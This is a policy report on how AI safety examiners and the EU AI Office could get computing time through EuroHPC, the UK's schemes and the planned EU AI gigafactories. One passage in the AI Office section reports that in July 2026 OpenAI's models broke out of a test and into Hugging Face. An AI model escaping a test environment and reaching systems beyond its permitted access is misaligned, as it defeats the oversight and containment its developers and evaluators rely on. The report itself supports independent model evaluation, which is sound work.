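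A start-up in the same city can get computing time much more easily. It applies to Fast Lane on 1 July and has a decision by 7 July. With 50,000 GPU hours, it can run one copy of the model continuously for three months and have about 15,000 hours left for other experiments. Its award would end in early October, about a week after the university team starts.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the university team, which could also apply for Development access. If it applied by 1 August, it should have an answer by mid-August, about six weeks after the release. EuroHPC judges these applications only on technical feasibility. A team that has to adapt its interpretability tools to a very large model could honestly describe that work as code development, but asking the model thousands of test questions would be harder to describe that way.

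As with the UK's large calls, it is better to have an award before the model comes out. A team that applied by the 30 April deadline with a research question not tied to one model would have had access from the end of May until late November. It could have started work on the model the day its weights appeared.

EuroHPC offers large awards more often than the UK does. AI for Science had six deadlines in 2026, while the UK's large calls came about half a year apart. The UK is quicker for small university projects, because Gateway takes applications all year and aims to provide access a month after each one. For small companies, EuroHPC's Fast Lane offers a decision in days and more than twice the hours of the UK's Rapid Access.

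### How three kinds of examiner would fare

University groups have the clearest right to use the AI for Science call. It focuses on "ethical Artificial Intelligence" and on foundation models, including large language models. It is meant for research that relies on AI models, as nearly all AI safety work does. The three criteria don't include whether a project matches a list of priority subjects, so a safety team doesn't start at the disadvantage it might face in the UK against teams working on fusion or medicine.

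The group should still read the detailed terms before applying. EuroHPC's 2024 call set a 10% limit on running finished models. If that limit still applies, the group could use only 8,000 hours of the smallest award to run the model as released, and would have to spend the rest on training.

University users must also share their results openly. The founding law requires an "open science approach" from everyone except small companies doing private innovation. This suits most academic work, but could be a problem for a team that finds an easy way to make a model help with biological weapons. The law leaves the detailed rules to EuroHPC's governing board. Sensible rules would let researchers publish general findings and withhold the dangerous details. A team doing this kind of work should agree on such an arrangement with EuroHPC in advance.

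A small evaluation company gets the best terms overall. It can use the fastest modes for free and keep its results private, which matters if it has signed a confidentiality agreement with a developer. Building a new testing tool would very likely count as innovation. Testing clients' models for a fee, which is the company's everyday work, is closer to an ordinary commercial service, and EuroHPC might reasonably ask the company to pay for the computing.

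Fast Lane is also the only large award fast enough to help with testing before a release, when outsiders usually have one to three weeks. A company told on a Monday that a test would begin the following week could have its chips in time. It could use the hours only for supporting work, unless the developer agreed to put closed weights on a EuroHPC machine.

It is less clear which access mode a non-profit evaluator could use. EuroHPC JU says the industrial modes are only for industry applicants. AI for Science is open to research institutes, and EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* counts private research institutions as eligible for open research, so an EU non-profit that publishes its research could probably apply. However, LUMI's summary says the free access is mainly for publicly funded research, and many safety non-profits rely on donations.

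Some non-profits might qualify for the industrial modes, because EU law generally defines an enterprise by whether it carries out economic activity, whatever its legal form. A non-profit that sells evaluations could argue that it is a small enterprise. One that refuses payment from developers to protect its independence, as METR does, would have a weaker case and so would find it harder to get computing time quickly.

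Because METR is American, it would need EuroHPC's governing board to admit it, which the board can do for organisations from any country in "duly justified cases" that take the EU's interests into account. Waiting for a board decision is impractical when a test lasts three weeks, so METR would do better to work with a European partner that already has an award.

Public testers can use AI for Science too, since it accepts public authorities. That seems to include the EU's AI Office, although the mode's deadlines, which fall every two months, don't suit a regulator that needs to act quickly.

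### Which machines UK applicants can use

EuroHPC lists the UK among the countries whose applicants can use its machines "acquired before 2020". It explains that the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU preserved access to machines partly funded by Horizon 2020, an earlier EU research programme.

The date is misleading because LUMI and Leonardo only started running in 2022. The founding law distinguishes machines by whether EuroHPC acquired them under its original 2018 regulation. The machines acquired that way very likely include LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5, as well as the smaller Vega, MeluXina, Karolina, Discoverer and Deucalion.

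UK access to JUPITER, Arrhenius and Daedalus is less certain. The 2021 law opens newer machines to countries associated with the EU's current Digital Europe or Horizon Europe programmes. The UK joined Horizon Europe in 2024, so on a plain reading its researchers qualify. But EuroHPC's guidance mentions the UK only for the older machines, and the EU has amended the law since 2021. A UK team should confirm its eligibility with EuroHPC before planning a project around JUPITER.

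The older machines are still useful. A UK evaluation start-up, for example, could apply to Fast Lane for 50,000 GPU hours on LUMI. Running a trillion-parameter model on twelve chips for the full three months would use just over half of that award. The University of Bristol and other UK groups could apply for time on LUMI through AI for Science.

The UK also has an antenna, linked to the German AI Factory HammerHAI. It may help UK companies with advice and training, but HammerHAI's own supercomputer was still on order in spring 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* shows that EuroHPC published its choice of supplier in March 2026.

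### Strategic and emergency access

The founding law allows EuroHPC to grant computing time outside its normal calls in two situations. Projects that are "strategic for the Union" can get time under special rules set by the governing board. The Commission can also ask for direct access in an emergency, or when it considers a case essential to the EU's security and defence.

OpenEuroLLM, a group of European universities, companies and supercomputing centres, has had strategic access to train open language models that cover the EU's languages. Training a family of large models takes years and uses several machines, so a project that had to win a new award every six months could stall halfway. Long-term access also lets the group plan its work and hire staff before it needs the computing time.

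Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a detailed simulation of the planet, has a similar arrangement. In October 2026, EuroHPC JU published a decision endorsing the project to receive computing time in 2027 and 2028. Safety researchers would also benefit from this kind of award.

It would also use little of EuroHPC's computing time. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model on JUPITER for a year, plus three training runs of 20,000 GPU hours each, would take about 200,000 GPU hours, or 0.2% of the EU's half of the machine's time that year.

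It is harder to establish whether any safety project has received strategic access. Destination Earth is the only research project named in the titles of the board decisions that EuroHPC published between August and late November 2026. This is weak evidence that none has, because it covers only four months and a decision's title needn't name the projects it approves.

A safety project would need to persuade the board that examining models is strategic for the EU. It could argue that the EU has already passed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and that independent researchers help to show whether they have done so. The board might reply that ordinary calls are enough, since most safety projects are small. That would be a fair answer for research on training methods, but a three-month wait can make the results of examining a new model out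 of date.

Emergency access could be much faster. Once the EU requests it, EuroHPC's executive director by law "shall grant" access, which leaves no room for a competitive review. The law mentions health, climate, crisis management and security, and an open-weight model that could help people attack hospitals or power grids might well qualify. But only the EU can make the request, so a university group that discovered such a danger would first have to convince the Commission.

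### Safety research on EuroHPC machines

At least one paper on a related question has used a EuroHPC machine. The study mentioned earlier, of when a model's answers become more alike, ran partly on Leonardo, which shows that a team with UK members can combine EuroHPC time with national resources. One example is far too little evidence to estimate how much safety research EuroHPC supports.

A proper count should be possible, because EuroHPC keeps more public records than the UK scheme. Its website has a section for awarded projects, and users must acknowledge EuroHPC in their publications and submit a report when their award ends. Someone could pick out the awarded projects on safety, robustness and interpretability, and then search papers for the acknowledgements.

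Such a count would miss some work. Small companies don't have to publish their results, so it could leave out evaluations done through the industrial modes. Researchers who got time through a host country might acknowledge the machine without mentioning EuroHPC. Many projects on medical or scientific AI also include some safety testing, and the person counting would have to decide whether to include them.

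Each EuroHPC host must report by 31 January on how people used its machine in the previous year, and the governing board monitors the EU's share by country and by type of user. Neither breakdown separates safety research from other work. EuroHPC could track this research by adding a box to its application form for projects that examine the safety of AI models, and publishing how many of these projects apply, how many receive awards and how many hours they use.

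## What the EU AI Office can run its evaluations on

The EU's AI Office can legally require a developer to let it examine a model, a power the UK's AI Security Institute lacks. But the law doesn't address the computing needed for these examinations, and EuroHPC's access modes don't give regulators priority. Most of the AI Office's testing will therefore probably run on developers' own machines or on rented cloud servers.

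### The power to examine a model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office has already requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work.

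The Commission can request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must set a period for providing access and mention the fines for refusing. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Since the Commission sets the period, the AI Office could arrange its computing before requesting access. Testers who depend on voluntary access must work within the one to three weeks they are offered.

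The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, written for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The Commission's online text of Article 92, which would mark any change made by the Omnibus, shows none.

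Article 92 doesn't mention model weights. The wording is broad enough for the Commission to argue that it covers them, but a developer could reply that an API is sufficient and that copying the weights would be dangerous. Even if the Commission won that argument, it would need somewhere secure to keep the weights.

Examiners could instead work on the developer's machines, using the developer's tools to look inside the model. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems to allow this, and it would need almost no public computing. But the developer would run the equipment and could watch what the examiners did.

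### The technical assistance contracts

Outside contractors are building many of the AI Office's tests. In spring 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the AI Office would soon invite bids for work worth €9.08 million. By the time the tender opened in July, the estimate had risen to €9.33 million, according to licitatia.ro's Romanian tender listing, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

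The tender has six lots, each a separate contract. Five cover particular risks and the sixth covers software for testing AI agents.

| Lot | Subject | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2 | Hacking | Unclear |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; lead unclear |
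| 5 | Risks to society | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| 6 | Interface for testing agents | Unclear |

*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) is the source for the details of lot 1, and SecureBio (2026) confirms them. *‘You should freak out’* (Irish Times, 2026) names the three organisations working on loss of control. It doesn't give a lot number, but the subject matches lot 3. Technopolis, the consultancy that forecast the UK's demand for computing, began its work in January 2026 and will continue until the end of 2028 (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026).

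Contractors on the five risk lots have broadly similar tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of ability would be worrying. They then build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework and write a standard procedure for assessing risk. The AI Office can also order more complex work, such as red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

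The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, mentions computing only in lot 6, which includes "Cloud infrastructure support". That phrase could mean that the contractor rents the machines, or just that it helps the Commission run its own cloud account. For the other lots, the notice doesn't specify whether the contractor, the Commission or the developer provides the computing.

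Who provides the computing power affects how secret the tests can be. The Commission wants the new tests to be private, presumably so that developers can't train their models to pass them. But an examiner who tests a closed model through an API sends every question to the developer's machines. The Commission could forbid the developer from keeping or reading the questions, but compliance would be hard to check. With an open-weight model, the AI Office could avoid the problem by running the tests on chips it controls.

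### How much computing the contracts could buy

The lots don't seem to have separate published budgets, but an equal split of the €9.33 million would give each about €1.56 million. At an assumed cloud price of €2 to €4 an hour for an H100, that would buy between 390,000 and 780,000 GPU hours if none of it went on staff. Running one copy of a trillion-parameter model on sixteen H100s for three years takes about 420,000 GPU hours, so each lot could run roughly one or two copies for that long.

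Most of the money will surely go on people, since workshops, red-teaming and uplift studies take a lot of expert time. If a contractor spent a tenth of an average lot on computing, it could afford 39,000 to 78,000 GPU hours. That would keep sixteen chips running for 100 to 200 days, enough to examine four to eight large open-weight models for 25 days each. This would be useful for testing finished models, but it would cover only two or three training runs like those in the study by Tice and colleagues.

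The same €156,000 would pay for nearly 8,000 long agent tasks on a closed model, even if a euro were worth only a dollar. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices given earlier, 1,000 such tasks cost about $20,000. Article 92 doesn't settle whether a developer can charge the Commission for access. If developers can't charge, the contractors could spend most of their computing budget on open-weight models.

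### What the Commission has or could rent

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, has helped the AI Office with methods. From September 2024 to June 2025, it coordinated a group of outside experts who studied how to decide which models count as general-purpose and which might pose systemic risks. The European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025) describes the six resulting reports. They deal partly with measuring the computing used to develop a model, which helps the AI Office decide which rules apply to it. The description doesn't mention the JRC supplying computing for evaluations, and it is unclear whether the JRC has suitable chips to lend.

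Renting computing power looks easier. In April 2026 the Commission awarded a €180 million contract for "sovereign cloud" services to four providers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system*. All EU institutions and agencies can use the contract, so the AI Office should be able to. One per cent of the contract is €1.8 million, more than an average lot of the technical assistance tender. However, the reported details don't include how many AI chips the providers offer or whether the AI Office has bought any computing time.

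The AI Office is also looking for people who understand these machines. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists specialists in AI chips and in the systems for training and running models. It also lists experts in protecting model weights and in confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is processing it, so that the machine's operator can't read it. The AI Office may be preparing to handle weights itself, but it would also need these skills to judge whether developers protect their own weights properly.

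### EuroHPC from a regulator's position

EuroHPC's machines would suit the AI Office's work on open-weight models, and time on them would be free. The largest AI for Science award is 360,000 GPU hours, nearly as much as the budget of an average lot would buy at €4 an hour. The AI Office could apply as a public authority, and the call for Regular Access has a separate track for projects led by the public sector, according to EuroHPC JU.

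The access modes include a separate track, but they don't give regulators a reserved share of the hours or a faster queue. The Commission sits on EuroHPC's governing board and could propose an arrangement for the AI Office, but it is unclear whether the two bodies have discussed one.

Without such an arrangement, the AI Office would have to compete in the ordinary calls. The EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026) describes these as "highly competitive" and says applicants need scientific excellence and technical readiness. A standard test of a model that might not comply with the law could be very important without being new science. The AI Office would also have to explain its plans to outside reviewers, some of whom might work with the company concerned.

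The application schedule is also a problem. According to IT4Innovations, Extreme Scale Access had deadlines on 4 May and 19 October in 2026, with decisions within six months. The October deadline was the first after the AI Office gained its powers, so an application then might not get an answer until April 2027. The developer could have replaced the model twice by then. The other access modes are faster, but an investigator who has just received an alert about a dangerous model can't wait even two months for the next deadline.

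EuroHPC's openness becomes the problem after the award. A developer could learn of an investigation from the public list of awarded projects before the AI Office was ready, and the results that users normally have to share could reveal trade secrets or the private tests.

The AI Office could avoid some of this by applying early with a general project, such as developing methods for testing large open-weight models. Development access would suit such a project well because it involves no scientific competition. The AI Office could then prepare its tests on EuroHPC and run the confidential part in a rented cloud. It would still need EuroHPC's agreement before using the award for an investigation.

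The AI Office is better placed than any other examiner to get computing time in an emergency, because it is part of the Commission, which can ask for emergency access to EuroHPC's supercomputers. This route would not help with a routine compliance check.

In 2024, Bas and Acelas proposed a simpler solution, a discretionary computing fund that the AI Office could use to evaluate frontier models. The AI Office could then start each evaluation without entering a scientific competition or telling reviewers which model it was investigating. The fund would also have to include cloud time or API credits to be much use for closed models.

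### What the AI Office has run so far

The AI Office does not seem to have announced any evaluation under Article 92 since its powers began, though it may have started one confidentially, so there is no public record of what one would run on. The Office's first known step was to send developers formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

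The law encourages the AI Office to start with questions, because it can test for compliance only if the information it gets is insufficient. It can investigate systemic risk without meeting that condition. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. To investigate a case like that, the AI Office would mainly need OpenAI's records and access to the models, which public supercomputers can't provide.

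The AI Office ran tests before it had enforcement powers. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes an international exercise on AI agents, with results published in July 2025. The AI Office was one of three participants that ran the cybersecurity tests. The exercise partly examined how to test agents reliably, since small changes in a test's design can change the result a good deal. This is decent evidence that the AI Office's own staff can run such tests, but the Commission didn't disclose which machines they used.

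A shortage of staff may limit the AI Office more than a shortage of chips. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the AI safety unit had over 40, in a reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The AI Office hopes to fill about 40 more posts in 2027, if the budget allows. Some will go to lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, and the contracts initially last a year.

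## The planned EU AI gigafactories

The EU wants companies to build seven AI gigafactories, each of which would eventually be at least three times the size of JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine. Public bodies would buy part of the computing time. Even a small part of that time would cover most of examiners' work, but the law doesn't reserve any for examiners, and the first sites will probably not open until late 2028.

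### Private sites with a public customer

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* added Article 12b, the legal basis for the gigafactories, to EuroHPC's founding law in January 2026. Under that article, a consortium finances, builds and runs each gigafactory. The EU can contribute up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, either by paying for part of it or by committing to buy computing time of the same value. One or more countries must at least match that contribution.

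The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking opened the tender on 30 July 2026 and chose to buy computing time. Public bodies will pay for it over five years at an agreed price, and the consortium will own the equipment. According to EuroHPC's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), each site needs at least €4–5 billion of investment. EuroHPC hopes that guaranteed public payments will make the sites less risky for private investors.

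The tender has one lot for medium sites and one for large sites, and every site would grow in two phases.

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| National money per site in phase 1 | At least €100 million | At least €200 million |
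| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Extra EU money per site in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Extra national money per site in phase 2 | At least as much as the EU | At least as much as the EU |

EuroHPC has committed money only for the first phase, €1 billion across the seven sites. The other €4 billion depends on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC and on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which the EU institutions were still negotiating when the tender opened. Without that money, a medium site might stay at about the size of JUPITER unless its owners paid for the expansion themselves.

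The sites could have far fewer chips than these figures, which are in H100-equivalents. EuroHPC counts one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips as 7.26 H100s, so about 3,400 of them would be enough for the first phase of a medium site, and about 13,800 for a full-size large one. But a Vera Rubin chip doesn't have seven times an H100's memory, so an allocation of H100-equivalent hours would be less useful for running very large models than the same number of hours on actual H100s.

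### How much of each site the public would get

The public share depends on the price per hour, which bidders will propose. Suppose an H100-equivalent costs €2 an hour. A medium site receives €200 million of public money over the five years of the first phase. That is €40 million a year, which buys 20 million GPU hours. One chip running all year provides 8,760 hours, so the public would have the equivalent of about 2,280 chips, or 9% of the site. At a large site, €400 million over the same five years buys 40 million hours a year, equivalent to about 4,570 chips, or 11% of the site.

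| Price per H100-equivalent hour | Medium site: hours a year and public share | Large site: hours a year and public share |
|---|---|---|
| €1 | 40 million, 18% | 80 million, 23% |
| €2 | 20 million, 9% | 40 million, 11% |
| €3 | 13 million, 6% | 27 million, 8% |
| €4 | 10 million, 5% | 20 million, 6% |

The prices in two worked examples in EuroHPC's tender documents come to about €2.00 and €2.40 per H100-equivalent hour, if a score of 100 in those examples represents one H100. EuroHPC made up these prices to show how it will compare bids, so they are only weak evidence of what it will pay. Bidders have some reason to bid lower, because price counts for a quarter of the final score.

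The amounts of public money are also maximums. The EU won't pay more than 17% of the cost of the equipment, so a medium site gets the full €100 million only if its first-phase equipment costs at least €588 million. For a site of the minimum size, that is €23,500 per H100-equivalent. A consortium that built more cheaply would receive less public money, though it could probably charge less per hour.

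The first phase would fund 200 million GPU hours a year across all seven sites at €2 an hour, half for the EU and half for the countries that contribute. The EU's half would be about the same as its current share of JUPITER. If EuroHPC set aside 1% of that half, examiners would have a million GPU hours a year. That would be enough to run seven copies of a trillion-parameter model all year on sixteen chips each, or to do fifty training runs of 20,000 GPU hours each.

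The public share would grow in the second phase. If the extra money arrived in full and EuroHPC also spent it over five years at €2 an hour, public bodies would have about 15% of a medium site and 23% of a large one while the two phases overlapped.

### Which clauses could help examiners

None of the access clauses in Article 12b mentions model evaluation, safety research or the AI Office. Several could still help examiners.

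| What Article 12b provides | Who it is for | Examiners who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Free use of the EU's share | Public bodies, small companies' own innovation, some EU-funded industrial research | The AI Office, public universities, testing start-ups |
| Reserved time with scheduling priority | EU-funded research and innovation projects | Safety groups with an EU research grant |
| Free time through an open competition | European projects developing open frontier models | Teams that test a model as part of such a project |
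| Extra time donated by member states | Mainly start-ups and small companies | Testing start-ups |
| Special rules for strategic projects | Projects that the EU considers strategic | Any examiner, if EuroHPC's board agrees |
| Special rules for security projects | Projects related to security | Examiners of hacking or weapons risks, if the board agrees |

The strongest promise of priority is the time reserved for EU-funded research. Article 12b requires that this research get both "guaranteed availability" and scheduling priority. A safety group with a long-running EU grant could therefore have chips ready when a new model came out. The AI Office's contractors might not qualify, because they work under service contracts, which EuroHPC might not count as research projects.

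More examiners qualify for free use, though it doesn't give them priority. Article 12b opens the EU's share to users in countries associated with Horizon Europe, including the UK. On a plain reading, the AI Security Institute and British public universities could use the gigafactories for free. A non-profit that relies on donations would probably have to qualify as a small company doing its own innovation or join an EU-funded project.

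The regulation allows EuroHPC to hold the competition for open frontier models but doesn't require it to. The competition is meant for developers, but examiners might gain the most in the long run. Winners must make their models widely available to public authorities and researchers. EuroHPC could also require them to share copies saved during training, so that examiners could see when a dangerous ability appeared. Examiners can't do this today for a frontier-size model without a developer's help.

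EuroHPC's Governing Board has to write the rules for strategic and security projects. Article 12b doesn't set a deadline, and it is unclear whether the board has adopted any rules. The Commission, which represents the EU on the board, has half the votes on access conditions. A decision needs its support and that of at least 55% of the participating member states, representing at least 65% of their combined population. The Commission could therefore block any rule it disliked, but it would need the support of most participating governments to give its own AI Office priority.

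It could make a reasonable case, because the regulation's introduction starts with the AI Act, and the AI Office can't enforce that act well without being able to test models. Other governments might answer that the gigafactories exist to make Europe more competitive, a purpose that comes up much more often in the text, and that the AI Office can rent computing power elsewhere.

Examiners could also ask a national government for computing time. According to guidance that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking issued before the tender, countries decide how to allocate the time they buy. A country that hosts a gigafactory could give its own safety researchers a fixed share of that time without asking the rest of the board. Countries without a site can buy time too.

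### What examiners could do with the time

EuroHPC divides the services it is buying into three layers. Layer 1 gives expert users direct control of the hardware, and layer 2 adds a managed software environment for building and training models. Layer 3 consists of ready-made AI services, such as models that the operator has already installed. In the first contract, half the computing time at medium sites and 40% at large ones goes to layer 3. EuroHPC can change that mix by up to 10% at the start and renegotiate it in later contracts.

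Layer 3 would suit behavioural testing. An examiner could send questions to an installed model without spending days setting it up, and the tender allows commercial models as well as open ones. But the operator will optimise the models, which might include compressing them, and compression can change a model's safety behaviour. The operator may also add its own safety filters. If a dangerous request went unanswered, the examiner would need to know whether the model had refused it or a filter had blocked it.

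Examiners need layer 1 or 2 to retrain a model or study its internals. At €2 per GPU hour, those layers would provide about 10 million GPU hours a year at a medium site and 24 million at a large one. That is plenty for examiners if other public users do not use it all.

But they would share the site with paying customers. For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large model, the consortium has to provide a single block of chips only "on a best-efforts basis". A training run at the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations would take about 7 million GPU hours at the higher speed used earlier. A large site could do it in a week using all 40,000 H100-equivalents. Public bodies would have enough hours for this but no right to use them all at once. If they used only their steady share of layers 1 and 2, the same run would take three and a half months.

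Most examinations are much smaller. One that uses sixteen chips would take up only a tiny fraction of a gigafactory, so the ordinary queue is a bigger concern for examiners than the best-efforts clause. Those testing a model before its release need a guaranteed start date, and only the reserved time for EU-funded research clearly provides one.

Large cloud companies could be the sites' main customers. They can run their part of a gigafactory under their own rules, without meeting all the requirements that keep data under EU control. The operator must still ensure their end users are screened. Some of these companies have a stake in frontier models, so an examiner might test a model at a site that depends on business from a company with a stake in that model. This needn't affect the results if the examiner works in an isolated section where the operator can't read the test questions.

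The arrangement could make closed models easier to examine. If a developer already ran its model at a gigafactory, the AI Office could ask to study it there, and the developer wouldn't have to send the weights anywhere else. The tender doesn't provide for this, so the AI Office would need the developer's agreement or have to rely on its powers under the AI Act.

The gigafactories don't have to be able to handle classified information. One that can't could still hold a company's model weights, which are usually commercial secrets rather than government ones. But it might not be able to run some tests of whether a model helps people build weapons, because governments may classify the questions or the answers.

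Sites that accept other sensitive work must add stronger protection, but bidders have little incentive to exceed the minimum. Extra isolation for sensitive work is one of several factors in EuroHPC's "quality of service" criterion, along with user support and general cybersecurity. The whole criterion is worth 15 of the 100 technical points, or 3% of a bid's final score. A developer would probably want much more than the minimum protection before trusting a site with its newest weights.

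### When the sites could open

EuroHPC first set a single deadline of 12 November 2026. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last few days.

On 5 November, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking postponed the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December. The Joint Undertaking also discarded every draft and bid already in its system, so the consortia had to submit them again. As of 5 December, it does not seem to have announced how many bids it received for the large sites.

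České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecommunications company, still intends to bid for one of the seven sites, according to Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín*.

Each consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to get the first phase running. When the tender opened, *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission was aiming for mid-2028. To meet that date, a consortium that took the full 18 months would have to sign by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. If EuroHPC needs six months to choose the winners and sign contracts, the large sites would have to open by December 2028 and the medium ones by February 2029.

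EuroHPC could take longer. The first-phase money comes from the EU budget that ends in December 2027, and if a contract is signed that month, the gigafactory could open as late as mid-2029. Once the second-phase money is available, the consortia have up to another year to expand.

At their current pace, frontier developers could release eight to twelve more generations of models before the end of 2028. Examiners who want to study today's models will have to use the existing machines, but the delay gives them time to influence the access rules before the sites have computing time to allocate.

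### The dispute over the scheme

Supporters want Europe to be able to train frontier models. The EU aims to close the gap with the United States and China, according to the Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The regulation describes even the most advanced AI Factories as mainly suitable for developing "middle-range" models. A gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about five months, compared with seven years on Isambard-AI.

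The EU also expects private investors to pay for most of the gigafactories. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to combine more than €10 billion of public money with €20 billion from companies, and that it raised the number of sites to seven after strong early interest. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites, according to Haeck's *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (2026).

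Much of that money is still uncertain. The EU had committed only about €1 billion of the €30 billion headline figure, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026). Matching national payments would bring the first-phase public total to €2 billion. Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for the first phase by October 2026, and Spain had secured another €50 million for the second, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The two governments had not agreed on a gigafactory. A large site could need up to €800 million of national money in the second phase.

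Demand is another concern. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the think tank Open Future, describes the public money as guaranteed demand and the sovereignty case as a gamble. The public share supports part of that criticism. If public bodies buy only about a tenth of a site's capacity, the consortium has to sell the rest, and large cloud companies are the customers most likely to need that much. A gigafactory could then be financially sound and still do little to make Europe independent of American technology. EuroHPC responds that such customers help a site get started, and it expects each consortium to plan how to bring in more European users over time.

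The sites will also need a lot of electricity. EuroHPC's minimum for the second phase is 120 megawatts of computing load at each medium site and 150 at each large one, or 930 megawatts in total. Running that load all year would use about 8 terawatt-hours. Actual use may be lower, because newer chips do the same work with less power and EuroHPC lets bidders justify a smaller load. According to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026), the Portuguese port of Sines already has the power and data cables for a gigafactory, and German investors are more worried about bureaucracy than about either.

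The sites will depend on American companies for their main chips because European companies can't yet supply them. EuroHPC scores bidders on the security of their supply and may negotiate joint contracts for chips, but neither would help much if the US government restricted exports. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that Brussels began demanding more powerful chips in November, which pushed the consortia towards Nvidia's most expensive models. If this changed the tender's specifications, the minimum sizes and chip scores given above may be out of date.

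Public bodies might also get more computing for their money by buying machines than by renting them. LUMI-AI, which costs €387.8 million, would have roughly 46,000 H100-equivalents if it had ten times LUMI's AI capacity. The first-phase public money for one large gigafactory is €400 million, which would be enough to rent only 4,570 H100-equivalents for five years at €2 an hour each.

The comparison somewhat favours LUMI-AI, because a gigafactory's price includes electricity, staff and services, and LUMI-AI's tenfold gain may refer to lower-precision arithmetic. These differences probably don't account for the whole gap, so EuroHPC should be able to negotiate a price well below €2. Examiners have another reason to prefer a publicly owned machine, because EuroHPC and the host country can put an urgent safety test at the front of the queue without negotiating with a private operator.

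## Whether to reserve public computing for safety research

Researchers and officials have suggested several ways to help examiners get computing time: reserving a fixed share of a public machine, giving public evaluators priority in the queue, building a separate secure cluster, and renting from commercial cloud companies. A small reserve and a priority queue would cost little and would mostly solve the timing problem for open-weight models. Examining closed models would require a secure cluster, and developers would have to agree to use it.

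### The proposals so far

In the EU, the most detailed proposal still seems to be Bas and Acelas's from September 2024. They wanted the AI Office to give most of its discretionary computing fund to academics and outside evaluators. They also suggested cutting the smallest award to about 200 node hours, or 800 GPU hours on a machine with four chips per node. EuroHPC's AI for Science mode still starts at 80,000 GPU hours, a hundred times as much. They also proposed that each AI Factory specialise in a research area, which could include AI safety.

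*Future of compute review*, a submission to the UK review that led to AIRR, recommended more computing for academics, especially those working on AI safety, security and beneficial uses of AI. The closest the UK has come to reserving a share for this work is the dedicated track that ministers promised AISI in a 2025 roadmap, but the track's size has not been published. The government also said in the roadmap that it would reserve part of AIRR for new kinds of chip, so it accepts reserves in principle.

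No UK or EU body seems to have proposed reserving a specific percentage of a public machine for safety research, and no parliamentary committee seems to have taken up the idea. Percentages are more common in proposals about AI companies. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing it had secured to aligning superintelligent AI, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A public machine has to serve medicine, physics and many other fields, so a much smaller share would be reasonable.

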